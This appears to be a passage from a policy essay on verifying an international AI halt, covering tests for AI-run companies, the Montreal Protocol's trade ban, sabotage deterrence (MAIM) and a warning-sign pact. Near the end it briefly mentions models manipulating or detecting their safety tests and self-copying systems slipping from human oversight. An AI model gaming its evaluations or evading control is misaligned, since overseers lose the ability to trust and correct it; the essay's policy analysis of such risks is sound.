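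Other tests would check whether managers approve AI decisions without thinking about them. If a manager approved 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she spent about seven seconds on each. Inspectors could ask her to explain some of them, or order the company to run for a week without AI. If it couldn't, that would be evidence that AI was running it, though companies also depend on software that doesn't run them, as an airline depends on its booking system.

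Whistleblowers would help less here than with secret laboratories. The parts maker's 30 technicians may know little about how the company sets prices or chooses suppliers, and perhaps only one person there knows that nobody reads the documents she signs.

Even a fairly accurate test would wrongly flag many companies. Suppose a country has a million companies and AI runs 1% of them. A test that catches 90% of AI-run companies and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 9,000 AI-run companies along with 49,500 others, so only about 15% of the flagged companies would be AI-run. A government could make checking manageable by covering only the largest companies or certain industries, such as food and electricity, but AI could then keep running everything else.

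A joint operating halt would not have to catch every company, however, because a single hidden parts maker would be far less dangerous than a hidden superintelligence project. Each member would mostly need to know whether a rival was letting AI run a large part of its economy. If 100,000 AI-run companies used 20 H100s each, they would need two million chips, enough to fill 200 data centers of a size that satellites can find.

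Inspectors who counted those chips still wouldn't know how many were being used to run companies. Governments might therefore settle for limiting the total compute each country could operate. That limit would be easier to check, but it would also restrict every other use of AI.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

Verification can show who is complying, but it doesn't give a country a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a treaty that gave countries one. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

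A country that stayed out could have benefited from other countries' protection of the ozone layer and also taken over their CFC business. The treaty reduced the second benefit by banning trade in CFCs, and in products that used them, between members and non-members. As more countries joined, the market left for outsiders shrank, and after enough had joined, the rest had little choice but to join too, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty also offered help through special terms for developing countries and an article on technical assistance, according to the text in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

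The treaty also could not take effect until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government that ratified early would therefore not have to obey the limits until most of its competitors did too.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate can at best create a coordination game. In such a game, each country wants to join if enough others do, and to stay out if they don't.

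Suppose there are 100 equal countries. Each gains 6 by staying out of a treaty but loses 0.2 in trade for every member, because members refuse to trade with outsiders. With 20 members, an outsider loses 4 and is better off staying out. With 40, it loses 8 and is better off joining. The tipping point is 30 members (6 ÷ 0.2). A treaty that started with fewer would tend to fall apart, while one that could not start until 67 countries had ratified it would begin well above the tipping point.

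With tax havens and small hold-outs, each country that joins an agreement gives those still outside more business. The trade ban reverses this, because each new member leaves outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. But members also lose trade when they enforce the ban, so outsiders may doubt that they will enforce it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

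### Where AI differs from CFCs

AI chips are a good target for a similar trade ban because they are physical goods, few companies make the best ones, and most countries have to import them. Members could refuse to sell chips or rent compute to outsiders, and each new member with chips to sell would make staying out more expensive.

The two-thirds threshold for the treaty to take effect would need changing, because the United States alone has received more than two-thirds of the world's new AI compute since 2022, so the treaty could begin with only one large member. Even a 90% threshold could be met without China if every other country joined, so negotiators would do better to name the United States and China as required members.

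A trade ban would work less well for an operating halt, because customs officers can't tell an AI-run factory's goods from any others. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that banning imports of those goods from non-members was not feasible. Governments could assume the worst about imports until suppliers prove otherwise, as the EU's border charge does when figures are missing, but they would still need proof they could trust.

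Chemical companies could also make money from substitutes for CFCs, whereas an operating halt would require companies to replace AI managers with human ones, at a cost that will rise every year if AI keeps improving.

Governments also had clearer evidence about ozone than they have about AI. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the treaty, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If China stayed out, members would have to cut off one of the world's largest economies, and Barrett's doubts about credibility seem strongest in that case.

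### Threatening sabotage

A state could also threaten a rival that refused to stop with sabotage, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They propose that states agree on increasingly serious responses, from covert interference to, as a last resort, open attacks. A state that feared these responses would have reason to let inspectors in and show that its projects were harmless.

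Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone would recognise a nuclear strike. Hendrycks has suggested that the red line for AI could be thousands of AI systems doing research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a state could approach this line in small steps, and rivals might notice too late to respond.

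In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and they argue that this has not tempted anyone to shut down the US power grid. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act.

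MIRI also argues that the plan to use threats to gain inspections is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a secret project unless it can detect the project, which may require inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies are already watching rival laboratories. Deterrence could begin with espionage, and inspections could follow once both sides wanted something more reliable. Relying on espionage at first might work for a giant data center, but it is less convincing for a small laboratory with a more efficient method.

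Sabotage might only delay a project. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably reached only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers could also restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay would still be useful, because a state that had to protect its project against attack would have less to spend on research.

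The most serious objection to a policy of threatening attacks is the risk of escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that neither side would know when its rival was close to superintelligence, and that mistaken fears could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger and say that agreed warnings would reduce it. They may be right about the cause, but the critics argue that such threats give each side another reason to expect an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the policy works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

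Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China's sabotage causes a delay of at least six months.
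- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down and does not risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a plan made up of fairly likely steps can still probably fail. Delaney thinks the arrangement's survival would depend crucially on verification, because a state that couldn't check on its rival would feel pressure to break out first.

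Others would rather make countries harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share some information, and strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he sees less need for either side to strike before it is too late. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict through resilience.

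However, resilience could make a halt harder to verify. Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it, but inspectors would then have trouble finding it too. A government would have to choose how much protection to give up so that others could verify a halt.

A state that felt threatened might also attack targets other than data centers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. Without TSMC's cooperation, other countries would lose their best means of tracking new chips. Ferguson prefers arms control, though in June he saw little sign of an agreement.

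### A pact without trust

Wagman's pact of agreed warning signs and brakes avoids both threats of attack and any need for friendship. She is a former head of Israel's money-laundering authority, and thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, build its own successor or help cause a biological catastrophe. The warning signs Wagman has in mind include:

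- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
- models getting better at manipulating their safety tests
- sharp increases in dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual growth in a developer's use of compute
- people losing sight of what increasingly independent systems are doing

If these signs showed that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards, each country would have to slow or pause the steps named in the pact. Governments would not have to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development or wait for a crisis before deciding what to do. The slowdown would be automatic only if the pact also settled who measures the signs and how bad they must get before countries have to act.

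Measurement could be difficult. Scher notes that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that researchers lack tests robust to this. Two governments could look at the same results and disagree about whether to stop. Compute use is probably the sign outsiders could measure best, but a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model without much extra compute.

Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and the penalty large enough that complying is the better choice. Suppose a country gains 30 if it cheats undetected but loses 60 if others catch it. It should comply if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If it would lose only 10, the chance would have to be above three in four. Imperfect inspections can therefore be enough when the penalty is large. But a penalty might be impossible to enforce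 once a country had built superintelligence, so the halt would have to work long before then.

Wagman does not discuss AI-run companies, but the idea might suit them better than an immediate operating halt would. Countries could watch for signs of dependence, such as the share of food or electricity that comes from companies unable to run for a week without AI managers. If that share passed an agreed level, those companies would have to keep enough trained people to take over. This could prevent the dependence that makes a shutdown impossible in Critch's story, without closing any AI-run firm. A country would also have its own reason to comply, because the same staff could keep the power on during a cyberattack.
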